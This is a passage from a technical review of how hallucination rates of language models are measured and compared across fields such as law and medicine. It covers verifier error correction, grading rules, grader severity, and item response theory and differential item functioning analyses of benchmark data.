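| The model has learned something false or outdated | 17.8 | 13.8 | 16.3 |
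| The model reasons badly from facts it has | 24.7 | 19.7 | 17.2 |
| The model breaks an explicit instruction | 15.4 | 15.8 | 10.9 |

A benchmark might have law questions that are 70% tests of reasoning and 30% tests of missing knowledge, with the proportions reversed in medicine. At the rates above, GPT-5.2 would have an error rate of 19% in law and 11% in medicine, even if it were no worse at law itself. Gemini 3 Pro would have error rates of 16% and 14%, so it would beat GPT-5.2 in law and lose to it in medicine. The mix of skills tested in each domain can therefore even reverse the ranking of two models.

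*PRISM* doesn't fully isolate these causes. The sets come from different sources and differ in difficulty, so the table can't show that bad reasoning is generally a bigger problem than missing knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is 100 minus the score, so using a comma when told not to counts as a hallucination. Models ranked differently on the four sets, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.68, so a single rate would hide differences between models.

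### Adjusting too much or too little

A gap that disappears after matching may still be real. *PhantomBench* (2026) points out that rare and specialized terms are common in law and healthcare, and that models fabricate more about rare concepts. If obscurity is partly why a field is hard for models, comparing only equally obscure questions removes part of the effect the tester wanted to measure, a problem statisticians call over-adjustment.

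The earlier model gets 10% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones wrong in both fields. Suppose the hard questions are the ones about rare facts. These again make up a fifth of the medical questions and half of the questions lawyers ask, but now they make up 80% of the law questions on the benchmark.

| Mix of law questions | Error rate in law | Error rate in medicine | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As on the benchmark | 42% | 18% | 24 points |
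| As in practice | 30% | 18% | 12 points |
| Same as in medicine | 18% | 18% | 0 points |

A law firm that relied on a fully matched comparison would wrongly conclude that law carries no extra risk, when the gap in practice is 12 points. The matched gap of zero is the right answer only for a researcher who asks whether the model handles equally rare facts worse in law.

The measure used to match questions on difficulty also affects which differences between domains the matching removes. If a developer trained a model on little legal text, most legal facts will be rare in its training data. Matching questions on how often their facts appear in that data would then hide the effect of this shortage, which the developer could fix. Matching on how popular a case is among lawyers would leave the effect visible.

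Matching on a noisy measure of obscurity causes the opposite error. If real obscurity accounts for half of the variation in page views within each domain, and noise for the rest, matching on page views removes only half of the average difference in obscurity. A tester might then mistake the effect of the remaining difference for a special weakness in law.

Questions about things that don't exist could avoid part of this problem. *PhantomBench* uses invented concepts and finds that models treat them much like rare ones. No model can know anything about an invented statute or disease, so comparing the two would hold knowledge equal across law and medicine, and abstaining or pointing out the invention would always be right. The tester would still have to make the inventions equally plausible, since a model may be more likely to accept a made-up disease with a convincing Latin name than a made-up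 statute.

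## Audits of verifiers: how checking changes the rate

Even if law and medical questions were equally difficult and a model answered them equally well, its measured fabrication rates could differ, because the verifier might make more mistakes in one field than in the other.

### How verifier errors create a gap

Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims about history and 1,000 about medicine, and 10% are false in each field. A verifier catches 90% of the false claims in both fields, but it also wrongly flags 2% of the true claims in history and 15% of those in medicine.

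| | History | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| False claims flagged | 90 | 90 |
| True claims flagged | 18 | 135 |
| Measured rate | 10.8% | 22.5% |
| Share of flags that are right | 83% | 40% |

The model fabricates equally often in both fields, yet medicine looks more than twice as bad.

A tester who knows how often the verifier errs can undo the distortion. Sensitivity is the share of false claims that the verifier flags, and specificity is the share of true claims that it lets through. If p is the true rate of false claims, then

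measured rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives

p = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The corrected rate for history is (0.108 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.088/0.88, or 10%. For medicine it is (0.225 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.075/0.75, also 10%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

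The correction needs separate figures for each domain. If the tester used the average specificity of 91.5% for both, the formula would give 3% for history and 17% for medicine. This 14-point gap is larger than the uncorrected 12-point gap because a shared correction subtracts the same amount from both rates and then divides them by a number below 1.

The figures also have to be precise. If the tester estimated the 85% specificity from 200 true medical claims, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 5 points, and the corrected rate for medicine could be from 4% to 16%.

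A smaller audit checks only the flagged claims. In the example, it would find 90 real errors in each field, which would show that the gap is spurious if the verifier misses false claims equally often in both. Testing that condition requires also checking claims that the verifier accepted.

### An audit of 606 flags in cardiology

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* describes an audit of both flagged and accepted claims. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about four European heart-disease guidelines from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, split the answers into single claims and compared the general medical ones with passages retrieved from the guidelines. The researchers ran the system three times with each of four retrieval methods, then hand-checked all 606 claims that the verifier had initially marked as refuted.

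| Result of the hand check | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True hallucination: the claim contradicts the guidelines | 284 | 47% |
| Verifier error: the claim agrees with the guidelines | 235 | 39% |
| Conflict between sources: another source supports the claim, and the guidelines do not directly contradict it | 50 | 8% |
| Version mismatch: the claim follows a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

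The tester has to decide whether source conflicts and version mismatches count as errors. Counting both would raise the number of errors from 284 to 371. This choice could affect domains differently, since fields that revise their rules often will produce more version mismatches.

The 606 flags include many repeats because the verifier often flagged the same claim under several retrieval methods or in several runs. When the researchers counted each distinct claim once, only 59 of 160 (37%) were true hallucinations.

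To look for missed errors, a practising internist reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts and found five wrong. The researchers adjusted for how they had chosen the sample and estimated that 3.2% of all 14,274 accepted claims, or about 450, were wrong.

By these figures, the verifier caught 284 of about 736 false claims, a sensitivity of roughly 39%. If all its other flags were false alarms, it wrongly flagged about 2.3% of the true claims. The false alarms still outnumbered the correct detections because most of the model's claims were true.

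The verifier flagged 4.1% of the claims it accepted or refuted, while the estimated true rate is 4.9%. The two are close only because the missed errors happened to offset the false alarms. The estimate is uncertain because the internist's sample is compatible with a true rate from 2.5% to 8.4%.

A verifier with this accuracy could also understate a real gap between domains. If 1% of claims were false in one field and 10% in another, it would flag about 2.7% and 6%. The tenfold difference would appear to be little more than twofold, even though the verifier was equally accurate in both fields.

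A second verifier helped only partly. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 the same claims and passages, and it refuted 82% of the true hallucinations but also 48% of the claims that the first verifier had flagged by mistake. Keeping only the claims that both models flagged would have raised the share of true hallucinations among flagged claims from 47% to 61%, but it would have missed 50 of the 284 true hallucinations.

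The kind of error may explain why checking was so hard. Two thirds of the distinct hallucinations were slightly wrong numbers or misstatements of how strongly a guideline recommends something. The verifier missed, for example, a heart-rate threshold given as 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170. Only 10% of the hallucinations cited a guideline for something it doesn't contain. A verifier might find errors more easily in a field where models mostly invent names or events.

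The system also rewrote claims the verifier judged refuted, so verifier errors could change the answers. Rewriting had introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors that the verifier still flagged in the final answers. In a field with more false alarms, such a system would rewrite more correct claims and could introduce errors into more of them.

The audit relied on one clinical expert and covered one specialty, so it can't show whether verifiers are less reliable in medicine than in other fields.

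### Claims that the sources do not settle

The cardiology system is a recent example of a claim-checking pipeline. In 2023, FActScore split biographies into single claims and checked each one. SAFE extended the approach in 2024 by using web search to check longer texts on many topics. More recently, Fan and colleagues used a pipeline for conversations, and Braslavski and colleagues used one for texts about rivers, disasters and cars.

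All of these pipelines depend on what their sources cover. Suppose 10% of claims are false in both medicine and law, and the sources settle 95% of the medical claims but only 80% of the legal ones. Even if the verifier makes no mistakes on the settled claims, the measured rates depend on how the tester treats the unsettled ones.

| Treatment of unsettled claims | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as errors | 14.5% | 28% |
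| Leave them out | 10% | 10% |
| Count them as correct | 9.5% | 8% |

Law can look twice as bad as medicine, equally good, or slightly better. Fan and colleagues count a claim as hallucinated if its cited source doesn't support it, a rule similar to the one in the first row. The cardiology pipeline accepts unverifiable claims, as in the last row.

Leaving out unsettled claims gives the right answer here only because the sources settle true and false claims equally often. An invented court case may not appear in any source, so a verifier may find nothing to contradict it. Leaving out such claims would hide some of the clearest fabrications.

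For questions about individual patients, the cardiology pipeline automatically marks every claim about the patient as unverifiable, because a general guideline can't confirm it. A wrong conclusion about the patient therefore never counts as an error. A legal pipeline built the same way would miss mistakes in applying a rule to a client's case.

Better retrieval can improve the verifier without any change to the model under test. Restricting the search to the relevant section of the right guideline raised the share of flags that were true hallucinations from 47% to 51%, and the number of distinct hallucinations caught from 42 to 47 out of 59. Verification may therefore work better in fields whose documents are easy to divide and label this way.

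### Grading rules that affect some domains more

Short-answer benchmarks avoid the coverage problem by comparing each response with a reference answer. But they need rules for near matches, and these rules can affect some domains more than others.

AA-Omniscience instructs its grading model to accept a number that is correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer, so "100.2 million" matches "100 million". Section numbers, version numbers and other identifiers must match exactly. If the reference answer is version 1.5.0 of the software library NumPy, "1.5" counts as incorrect, even though the grading prompt describes it as "correct but incomplete".

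Identifiers are common in law and software. Suppose that 10% of a model's answers in law and 10% in health are near misses, and that identifiers account for six in ten of the near misses in law and one in ten in health. If the grading model marks the other near misses as correct or partly correct, the exact-match rule for identifiers adds 6 percentage points of incorrect answers in law and 1 in health.

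A strict rule is often reasonable for law, because a wrong section number can send a lawyer to the wrong provision. Part of the resulting gap would still come from the rule, not from a greater tendency to fabricate. Software questions also get a lenient rule that treats code with different placeholder names as equivalent, so the overall effect on software is harder to predict.

The prompt's examples are not fully consistent either. A height of 1.75 metres counts as correct when the reference answer is 1.73, contrary to the rule about significant figures. An answer of "28.1 million" counts as only partly correct when the reference is 28 million, but "100.2 million" counts as fully correct when the reference is "100 million". Results for questions about quantities may therefore depend on which example the grading model follows.

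Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grading model because it agreed with human graders more closely than three alternatives did. They don't report how often it agreed, either overall or by domain.

Other legal benchmarks are similarly strict. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do legal work, counts a citation as a hallucination if it has the right statute and article but the wrong paragraph.

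The rate also depends on which parts of an answer the checker counts. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator checked each mention of a law or a court precedent. The hallucination rate was 15% for laws and 67% for precedents. The overall rate would be 20% if 90% of the mentions were of laws and 62% if 90% were of precedents. Checking only citations misses errors in the legal argument.

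### What counts as an error in law and medicine

In law, a true answer can still count as a hallucination. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three commercial legal research tools and GPT-4 on 202 questions in *Hallucination-Free?*. They counted a response as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support what it said. One of their examples correctly states that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage, but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. Without a citation, the same statement would count as incomplete rather than hallucinated.

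A medical benchmark that checked only whether statements were true would accept the equivalent of the *Miranda* answer. Comparing its rate with the one Magesh and colleagues report would make law look worse because of their extra requirement. A model that cited fewer sources would also have fewer chances to fail that requirement.

Magesh and colleagues calculate the hallucination rate per response, so it also depends on response length. Westlaw's tool hallucinated in about a third of its responses, roughly twice as often as the other two legal tools, but its answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 and 175 for the others. Longer answers contain more statements that could be wrong, as with the coding responses in the study by Fan and colleagues. If models write longer answers about law than about medicine, the rate per response can be higher for law even when individual statements are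 equally reliable.

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) proposes a stricter standard. A legal claim passes only if its source exists, supports the claim, applies to the user's situation, is up to date and has the legal status the answer gives it.

In the main example, someone who lost a case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A model that answers yes can cite a real rule that sets a 30-day limit for ordinary civil cases, but the limit is 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A pipeline that splits the answer into separate claims could correctly accept the claim about the 30-day rule without detecting that the rule doesn't apply to this user.

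Under this standard, a model that refuses to answer avoids false claims but still fails if it could have given part of the answer or asked for missing information, such as the jurisdiction. In most of the benchmarks above, the same refusal would lower the hallucination rate or leave it unchanged.

Taranukhin and Shwartz tested the standard on 18 answers they wrote themselves, so their pilot shows how the labels work but not how often real models fail. They concede that the proposal would be less urgent if it rarely changed models' rankings or apparent weaknesses. Applying it to 250 questions would take an estimated 125 to 250 hours of expert work.

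If testers applied this standard only to law, they would raise the rate for law relative to other fields. Medicine has similar cases, such as a dose that is right for adults but wrong for a child. For a fair comparison, testers would have to check in both fields whether a true general statement applies to the person asking.

Medical definitions can be broad in other ways. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) counts any misleading medical content as a hallucination. Seven annotators with medical degrees or similar expertise reviewed models' responses to 20 published case reports. One annotator marked a response for leaving out the patient's earlier gastric bypass, which was important for the diagnosis. Two others instead objected to the timeline the response gave for clinic visits and findings. Leaving out a relevant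 operation can be dangerous, but a benchmark that counts only false statements would ignore it.

The annotators often disagreed. On an overlap index from 0 to 1, their agreement was 0.27 on the type of hallucination and 0.35 on how risky it was. Kim and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of telling serious errors from acceptable omissions in a summary. Choosing different annotators could therefore change the measured rate noticeably.

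*HalluScore*, an Arabic benchmark, excludes law because laws differ between Arab countries. A legal question could therefore have several correct answers, and a verifier with a single reference answer would mark some of them wrong. The benchmark also excludes questions in other fields when reliable sources disagree. These exclusions make grading more reliable, but the remaining questions cover only the more settled parts of each field. Magesh and colleagues instead specified the jurisdiction in some of their questions, for example by asking what the law requires in a particular federal circuit.

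### Harsh and lenient grading models

Grading models also differ in severity, meaning that some give lower grades than others to the same work. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a preregistered audit of language models that score essays, found a gap of 2.72 logits between the most lenient and the most severe. With that gap, an answer that had a 20% chance of passing a pass-or-fail test under the most severe model would have a 79% chance under the most lenient.

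Testers often choose a grading model by how well its scores correlate with human scores. But a correlation doesn't change when a grader lowers every score by the same amount. In the essay audit, the graders' correlations all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, even though some graded much more harshly than others.

Severity can be added to the Rasch model from the theory section:

logit P(accepted) = θ(model, domain) − b(item) − s(grader, domain)

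If a grader is equally severe in law and medicine, its severity s is the same in both and doesn't affect the gap in logits. If the grader is harsher in law, the effect looks the same as if the law questions were harder or the models knew less law. Comparing several graders could show that one is relatively harsh in law, but not whether that grader is too harsh or the others are too lenient. Deciding that requires correct verdicts from another source, such as an expert audit.

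Severity may not stay constant. An exploratory analysis in the essay audit found that it varied with essay quality. It might also vary between domains, although the audit covered essay scoring and not factual accuracy.

Researchers have also used IRT to study how consistent graders are. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats the answer being graded as the test-taker and different versions of the grading prompt as the items. The versions include a paraphrase, one with an added line break and one with a typo. The formula has the same form as the two-parameter model, but θ is the quality of the answer, and b is the quality at which the grader has a 50% chance of giving at least a certain number of points when using that version. If b changes when the prompt contains a typo, the grade depends on something irrelevant. An analyst could fit this model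 separately to legal and medical answers to see whether grading is less stable in one field. This would not show whether the grades are correct, because a stable grader can make the same mistake every time.

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits Rasch models to judgements by human graders and language models, then compares which cases remain unexpectedly hard for each group. If some legal answers were unusually hard for language models to grade but not for lawyers, expert reviewers could concentrate on those.

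Several studies report how well checkers agree, but they use different tests and measures. Two of them use Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

| Field | Checker | Compared with | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Human experts (Magesh and colleagues) | Another human grader, on 48 responses | 85%, kappa 0.77 |
| Medicine | GPT-4.1-mini (cardiology audit) | GPT-5.4, on 906 verdicts | 74%, kappa 0.51 |
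| Medicine | Seven annotators (Kim and colleagues) | One another, on 20 cases | Overlap of 0.27 for type and 0.35 for risk |
| Research | Language model with web search (Fan and colleagues) | Two human annotators, on ten responses | 88% |

The legal graders gave each response one of three labels, while the medical annotators had to find and classify individual errors, so the figures don't show that legal answers are easier to check than medical ones. High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because two checkers can make the same mistake. To correct a measured gap between law and medicine for verifier error, a tester would need the same verifier's sensitivity and specificity in both fields, and none of these four comparisons provides them.

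## Re-analyses of item-level data with IRT and DIF

Public leaderboards have stored the individual answers of thousands of models, and several research teams have applied IRT and DIF tests to these records. Most of these studies measure accuracy. One includes a truthfulness benchmark, but the researchers did not compare domains.

### Science and non-science questions in MMLU

Paquin and Jain come closest to a test of domains. They took the answers of 1,000 open-weight models to all 14,042 MMLU questions and used the benchmark designers' categories to divide its 57 subjects into STEM (19 subjects, 3,153 questions) and non-STEM (38 subjects, 10,889 questions). The designers put law with the humanities and most medical subjects in a mixed group called "other". Both groups count as non-STEM, so the split can't show how law and medicine differ.

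Paquin and Jain first checked whether the STEM questions and the other questions measure the same ability. They fitted an IRT model that gives each language model a separate trait level for each group, and the two levels correlated at 0.965. They then hid 5% of the responses and predicted them from the rest. Using two trait levels predicted the hidden responses significantly better than using one, but the log-likelihood rose by only 244 over some 700,000 responses, or 0.0003 per response. A single trait level describes most of the language models well. Qwen2-72B is an exception, with a STEM level 0.88 standard deviations above its level on the other questions.

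For their main test, they predicted each question's difficulty from nine features of its text, such as how rare its words are, how many reasoning steps it seems to need, and its entity density (the share of its words that belong to names). If the metric level of item-side invariance holds, each feature has the same slope in both parts of the benchmark.

A Wald statistic measures how far the nine differences in slope are from zero, given their uncertainty. The textbook threshold for significance at the 5% level is 16.9. If we treat the questions as independent, the statistic is 138.36. But questions in the same subject share topics, sources and formats, so the effective sample is closer to 57 subjects than to 14,042 questions. Allowing for this lowers the statistic to 28.21. The textbook threshold is also too low for so few subjects. A bootstrap, which repeatedly generates data with equal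 slopes, gave a threshold of 34.7 and a p-value of 0.060.

When Paquin and Jain tested the features one at a time, only entity density remained significant after every correction. In STEM, a question one standard deviation higher in entity density was 0.14 standard deviations harder. In the other domains, it made no difference. Paquin and Jain suggest that a name in a science question adds a constraint to the reasoning, while a name in a history question helps a model recall the answer, but they didn't test this directly.

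The study's weakest point is that its nine features predict only 7% of the variation in difficulty in STEM and 4% elsewhere. A language encoder given the whole question, including the answer options, predicted 13%, about as much as the subject label alone. Most of what makes an MMLU question hard for a model therefore cannot be predicted from its text, at least with these methods. A tester who matched law and medical questions on features like these would leave more than 90% of the variation in difficulty uncontrolled.

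Two of the other results could also have come from an arbitrary grouping of subjects. Of the 50 best models by overall score, 11 (22%) are not among the 50 best in STEM, but about as many drop out when models are ranked on a random set of 19 subjects. The features also predict difficulty better in STEM than elsewhere, but when Paquin and Jain shuffled whole subjects between STEM and the rest, gaps at least that large appeared 8% of the time.

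The main test leaves out the difference in average difficulty. Including it raises the unclustered statistic from 138 to 376, but because of the identification problem, the increase doesn't show that the questions in one part are harder.

Paquin and Jain also tried to estimate everything in one step, using a model similar to those with built-in domains described earlier. It had slopes that vary by domain, random effects for subjects and a residual for each question. The approach failed even with 14 million responses. Longer runs reversed the sign of two of the nine differences between domains, because the residuals had captured variation that the features should have explained.

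### Law, medicine and wrong answer keys

Xie and colleagues compared law and medicine more directly, also using MMLU data. They ranked their 4,272 models in each subject and compared each ranking with the models' general ranking.

| Subject | Rank correlation with the general ranking |
|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 1.000 |
| Professional law | 0.993 |
| Professional medicine | 0.988 |
| Global facts | 0.697 |
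| College mathematics | 0.442 |

These models thus rank in almost the same order in law and medicine, but in a very different order in college mathematics. The method somewhat exaggerates the agreement because it pulls each subject's trait levels towards a general trait to reduce noise. The result also applies only to accuracy, and models with equal knowledge of law may still differ in how often they abstain.

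Nearly a fifth of the questions had an estimated discrimination of zero, so they did not help to rank the models. On average, models answered 17% of these correctly, less than the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. Either most models are misled by a wrong option, or the answer key is wrong. Xie and colleagues found such questions especially common in six subjects, including professional law, virology and formal logic.

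Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use this kind of pattern to find wrong answer keys. They collected the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks and fitted two curves to each question, one in which the chance of agreeing with the key rises towards 100% as models get more able and one in which it falls towards zero. If the falling curve fits better, the question probably has a wrong key. Among the 200 questions with the strongest signal, 95% had a wrong key, excluding questions with no clear best answer.

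GPT-5.4 classified keys as wrong by combining the judgements of several strong models, so an error these models share could count as a correction. A misconception that more able models repeat more often would also produce a falling curve. In that case the key would be right, and deleting the question would remove evidence of a real failure of truthfulness.

Wrong answer keys can make some domains look harder than others. Paquin and Jain matched their MMLU questions with an earlier check of the answer keys, which had found errors in 4.7% of the STEM questions and 7.0% of the others. Questions with errors were about 2 logits harder than the rest. The difference in error rates would therefore make the average non-STEM question look harder by 0.023 × 2, or about 0.05 logits. That is negligible here, but a domain with wrong keys in 20% of its questions would look about 0.4 logits harder than it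 would with correct keys.

### DIF between model families

In an appendix, Paquin and Jain applied the Mantel-Haenszel test to families of models. They sorted the models into ten ability bands and compared three families with 319 Llama models. The share of questions with intermediate or large DIF, by the ETS categories, was 43% for Mixtral, 45% for Solar and 30% for Yi. For each family, the share was 7 to 8 percentage points higher in STEM than in other subjects, and the difference remained after they purified the matching score.

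These shares are probably too high. The 1,000 models represent only about 50 combinations of base family and size, but the test treats them as independent. The test also matches models on one overall ability, so it counts a family's real strengths, for example in physics, as DIF.

The choice of matching score can change how many items show DIF. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) audited a benchmark that tests whether models refuse harmful requests. When the audit matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on one overall refusal score, 13 items showed DIF. When it matched them within a type of harm, most types showed none. To limit false alarms, the audit simulated 5,000 datasets with no group difference, took the largest DIF statistic from each, and counted an item only if its statistic exceeded the 95th percentile of those largest values.

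Matching within law could remove a model family's advantage on legal questions in the same way, but it would not show whether models in general do worse in law.

DIF can also affect which of two similar models comes out ahead. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, studied this with thousands of models from five families: Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi. Their method has four steps:

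1. Split the models into two halves so that no account that uploaded models has any in both.
2. In one half, estimate how much better or worse each family does on each question than its models' abilities predict. The abilities can have many dimensions, up to 128 in the results.
3. Keep the half of the questions with the smallest differences between families, and weight them to preserve the benchmark's mix of subjects and difficulty.
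4. Use these low-DIF questions to score the models in the other half, then repeat with the halves swapped.

Zheng and Yang then looked at near-tied pairs of models, which come from different families and accounts and have full scores within one percentage point of each other. Any shorter test will reverse the order of some of these pairs, so they also drew 1,000 random subsets with the same length and mix of questions.

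| Benchmark | What it tests | Near-tied pairs | Reversed on low-DIF questions | Reversed on random questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Harder academic questions | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Reasoning tasks | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | Academic questions | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | How a passage continues | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | What a pronoun refers to | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

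On MMLU-Pro, the order of two near-tied models on the full benchmark barely predicts their order on the low-DIF questions, given that chance alone would reverse 50% of pairs. On WinoGrande, removing the high-DIF questions had no more effect than removing questions at random. The overall rankings changed little on all five benchmarks, with only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs of models from different families changing order.

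Family differences explain only part of the extra reversals. In the four benchmarks with an effect, near-tied models from the same family also reversed order about 10 points more often than on random questions. No family gained consistently from the low-DIF questions. Two language models compared 250 high-DIF questions with similar low-DIF ones and found no reliable difference in content, so the cause of the DIF remains unknown.

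Zheng and Yang warn that the low-DIF questions are not a better measure of ability, since the adjustment may have missed real differences between families. Their result still means that a one-point lead on a benchmark's law questions is poor evidence that one model knows more law than another, because a different selection of equally hard questions might reverse the lead.

### The same questions in eleven languages

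Dhar and colleagues study groups of items rather than groups of models. They tested 102 models on MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems, in 11 languages, and 103 models on 400 MMLU questions in seven languages.

In their anchor method, the analyst fits a Rasch model to each language separately and ranks the questions by difficulty. The quarter of the questions whose ranks vary least between languages become the anchors (63 of the 250 mathematics problems). The analyst then shifts each language's scale until the anchors are as difficult on average as in English, and compares the remaining questions across languages.

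Suppose the anchors have an average difficulty of −0.5 in English and 0.3 in Swahili. The Swahili scale then moves down by 0.8 logits. A problem with a difficulty of 0.2 in English and 2.0 in Swahili is 1.8 logits harder in Swahili. The language as a whole accounts for 0.8 of that difference, and the remaining 1.0 is DIF. Dhar and colleagues limit the expected share of false alarms among the flagged questions to 5%.

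On average, 48.3% of the tested mathematics problems and 31.8% of the tested MMLU questions showed DIF relative to English. These percentages leave out the anchors, which the method selects for their stability. If none of the anchors has DIF, about 36% of all 250 mathematics problems have it. Swahili also raises the MMLU average considerably, with DIF on 69% of the tested questions compared with an average of 24% for the other five languages.

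The average shift was 1.14 logits in mathematics and 1.50 on MMLU, but some of this is sampling error. If 95 of 100 models answer a question correctly in each language, the difference between its two difficulty estimates has a standard error of about 0.65 logits. MMLU had a larger average shift but fewer significant results, which suggests that its estimates are noisier. All the models have fewer than 20 billion parameters, and the shifts might be different for stronger ones.

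Whether question difficulty is more stable in science depends on the measure, and on whether medicine and STEM are counted together. Dhar and colleagues, who count medicine as science, report that difficulty is more stable in science than elsewhere. Their measure, Kendall's W, is 1 when the questions have the same order of difficulty in every language, and it averages 0.65 in science and 0.56 elsewhere. But STEM questions showed DIF most often, at 45%, compared with 26% in medicine and 24% in the humanities. The average shift was also larger in STEM than in the humanities, at 1.7 logits against 1.2.

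For a comparison of law with medicine, the more important finding is how much a question's difficulty changes when only its language changes. A legal and a medical question matched by hand have far less in common than a question and its translation, so individual matched pairs will often differ in difficulty by a logit or more. A tester would need many pairs for these differences to average out, and they would average out to zero only if the matching did not favour either field.

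### People and chatbots on the same exam

People can serve as a reference group for fixing the unknown constant between domains only if questions that are equally hard for people are also equally hard for models. In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026) tested this for individual questions. They compared students with six chatbots on a 22-question chemistry test and on the 40 mathematical questions of a university entrance exam.

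Logistic regression flagged 10 questions on each test. To check for false alarms, the researchers replaced the chatbots with random groups of students and ran the analysis 50 times. In these runs, logistic regression flagged nothing on the entrance exam, but it flagged three chemistry questions between 8 and 11 times each. All three correlated poorly with the rest of the test, and one was among the 10 flagged in the original chatbot analysis.

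Mantel-Haenszel flagged far more questions, 17 in chemistry and 29 on the entrance exam, but it also falsely flagged many more in the placebo runs, so Zeinfeld and colleagues prefer logistic regression. All 20 questions that logistic regression flagged also appear in the published Mantel-Haenszel list, but with the opposite direction. On chemistry question 6, for example, 92% of students and 48% of chatbot runs were correct, yet the question is listed as favouring chatbots. The two groups had similar success rates overall, so the signs in the Mantel-Haenszel list are probably reversed.

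Two chemistry experts examined the questions that logistic regression had flagged. The chatbots did relatively well on questions that depend on a formal rule or a common student misconception, and relatively badly on those with diagrams, subtle wording or long calculations. These differences appeared within a single subject, so one domain could be harder for models than another simply because it has more diagrams, even if people find both equally hard.

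The evidence is limited because the 120 chatbot responses came from running six chatbots 20 times each, which provides much less information than testing 120 separate models would. Three of the six were older versions that scored much lower than the newer ones. The study measures correct answers, and the researchers scored skipped questions as wrong, so it can't separate abstention from error.

### Truthfulness as a factor in safety benchmarks

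*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* is the only one of these studies with a measure of truthfulness. The researchers tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and fitted a separate two-parameter IRT model to each benchmark. They then used factor analysis on the 134 models with a complete set of scores, to look for a few underlying traits that could explain the correlations between benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variance in the models' trait levels, two explained 69% and three 77%.

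| Factor | Benchmarks | Behaviour tested |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in reverse, OR-Bench-Hard | Refusing harmful requests; OR-Bench-Hard instead rewards answering harmless ones |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Avoiding false answers; refusing harmful requests |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Refusing harmful requests; handling health requests that may be harmful |

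The truthfulness factor had a correlation of only 0.01 with refusal strictness, so a model that refuses many harmful requests is not necessarily more truthful.

However, the name "truthfulness" fits only one of the factor's two benchmarks. Do-Not-Answer tests whether models refuse harmful requests, and its correlation with TruthfulQA is 0.52, so the two share about 27% of their variance. The factor could reflect something else that raises scores on both, such as careful wording. The number of factors is also uncertain. Some criteria support three and others two, and the researchers consider it well established only that there are at least two.

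The scoring of TruthfulQA adds noise. A program scores each answer by its similarity to reference answers, so an answer near the threshold can be scored either way. When the researchers retested the same models, the scores changed on a median of 25% of TruthfulQA items, compared with 2.8% of Do-Not-Answer items. A DIF test on such data would need many more models to detect a difference of a given size.

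The study also shows how to make IRT estimates more stable when there are few models. If an item perfectly separates the stronger models from the weaker ones, its estimated discrimination grows without limit. The researchers prevent this by regularising the estimates with a prior distribution that makes extreme values unlikely. To test this approach, they split the models into two halves, picked the 25 most discriminating items in one half, and checked how much of that discrimination remained in the other.

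| Benchmark | Discrimination retained without regularisation | With regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

Without regularisation, most of the apparent discrimination of the best items was therefore noise. An analyst comparing discriminations between two domains or two model families could easily mistake this noise for non-uniform DIF. Regularisation reduces the problem, but even with it the top items lost a quarter to a third of their discrimination.

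Another experiment in the study simulated something like a model that is cautious in only one field. The researchers instructed models to be extremely cautious, either on all HarmBench items or only in the category of harm where each model was weakest. They then calculated a person-fit statistic, which measures how improbable a model's pattern of successes and failures is given its overall level. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of ordinary models, the statistic flagged 90% of the runs in which the caution applied to one category.

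An analyst could use the same statistic to find a model that abstains unusually often on medical questions. It would not reveal a tendency shared by all the models to abstain more in medicine, because the item parameters come from those same models and would already reflect that pattern.

### Whether anyone has tested fabrication by domain

No published study appears to have tested fabrication for DIF or item-side invariance across fields such as law and medicine. Each study above lacks at least one part of such a test.

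| Study | What counts as success | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Paquin and Jain | Correct answer | STEM and non-STEM questions; model families |
| Xie and colleagues | Correct answer | 56 subjects |
| Zheng and Yang | Correct answer | Model families |
| Dhar and colleagues | Correct answer | Languages |
| Zeinfeld and colleagues | Correct answer | Students and chatbots |
| *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* | Refusal | OpenAI and Anthropic models |
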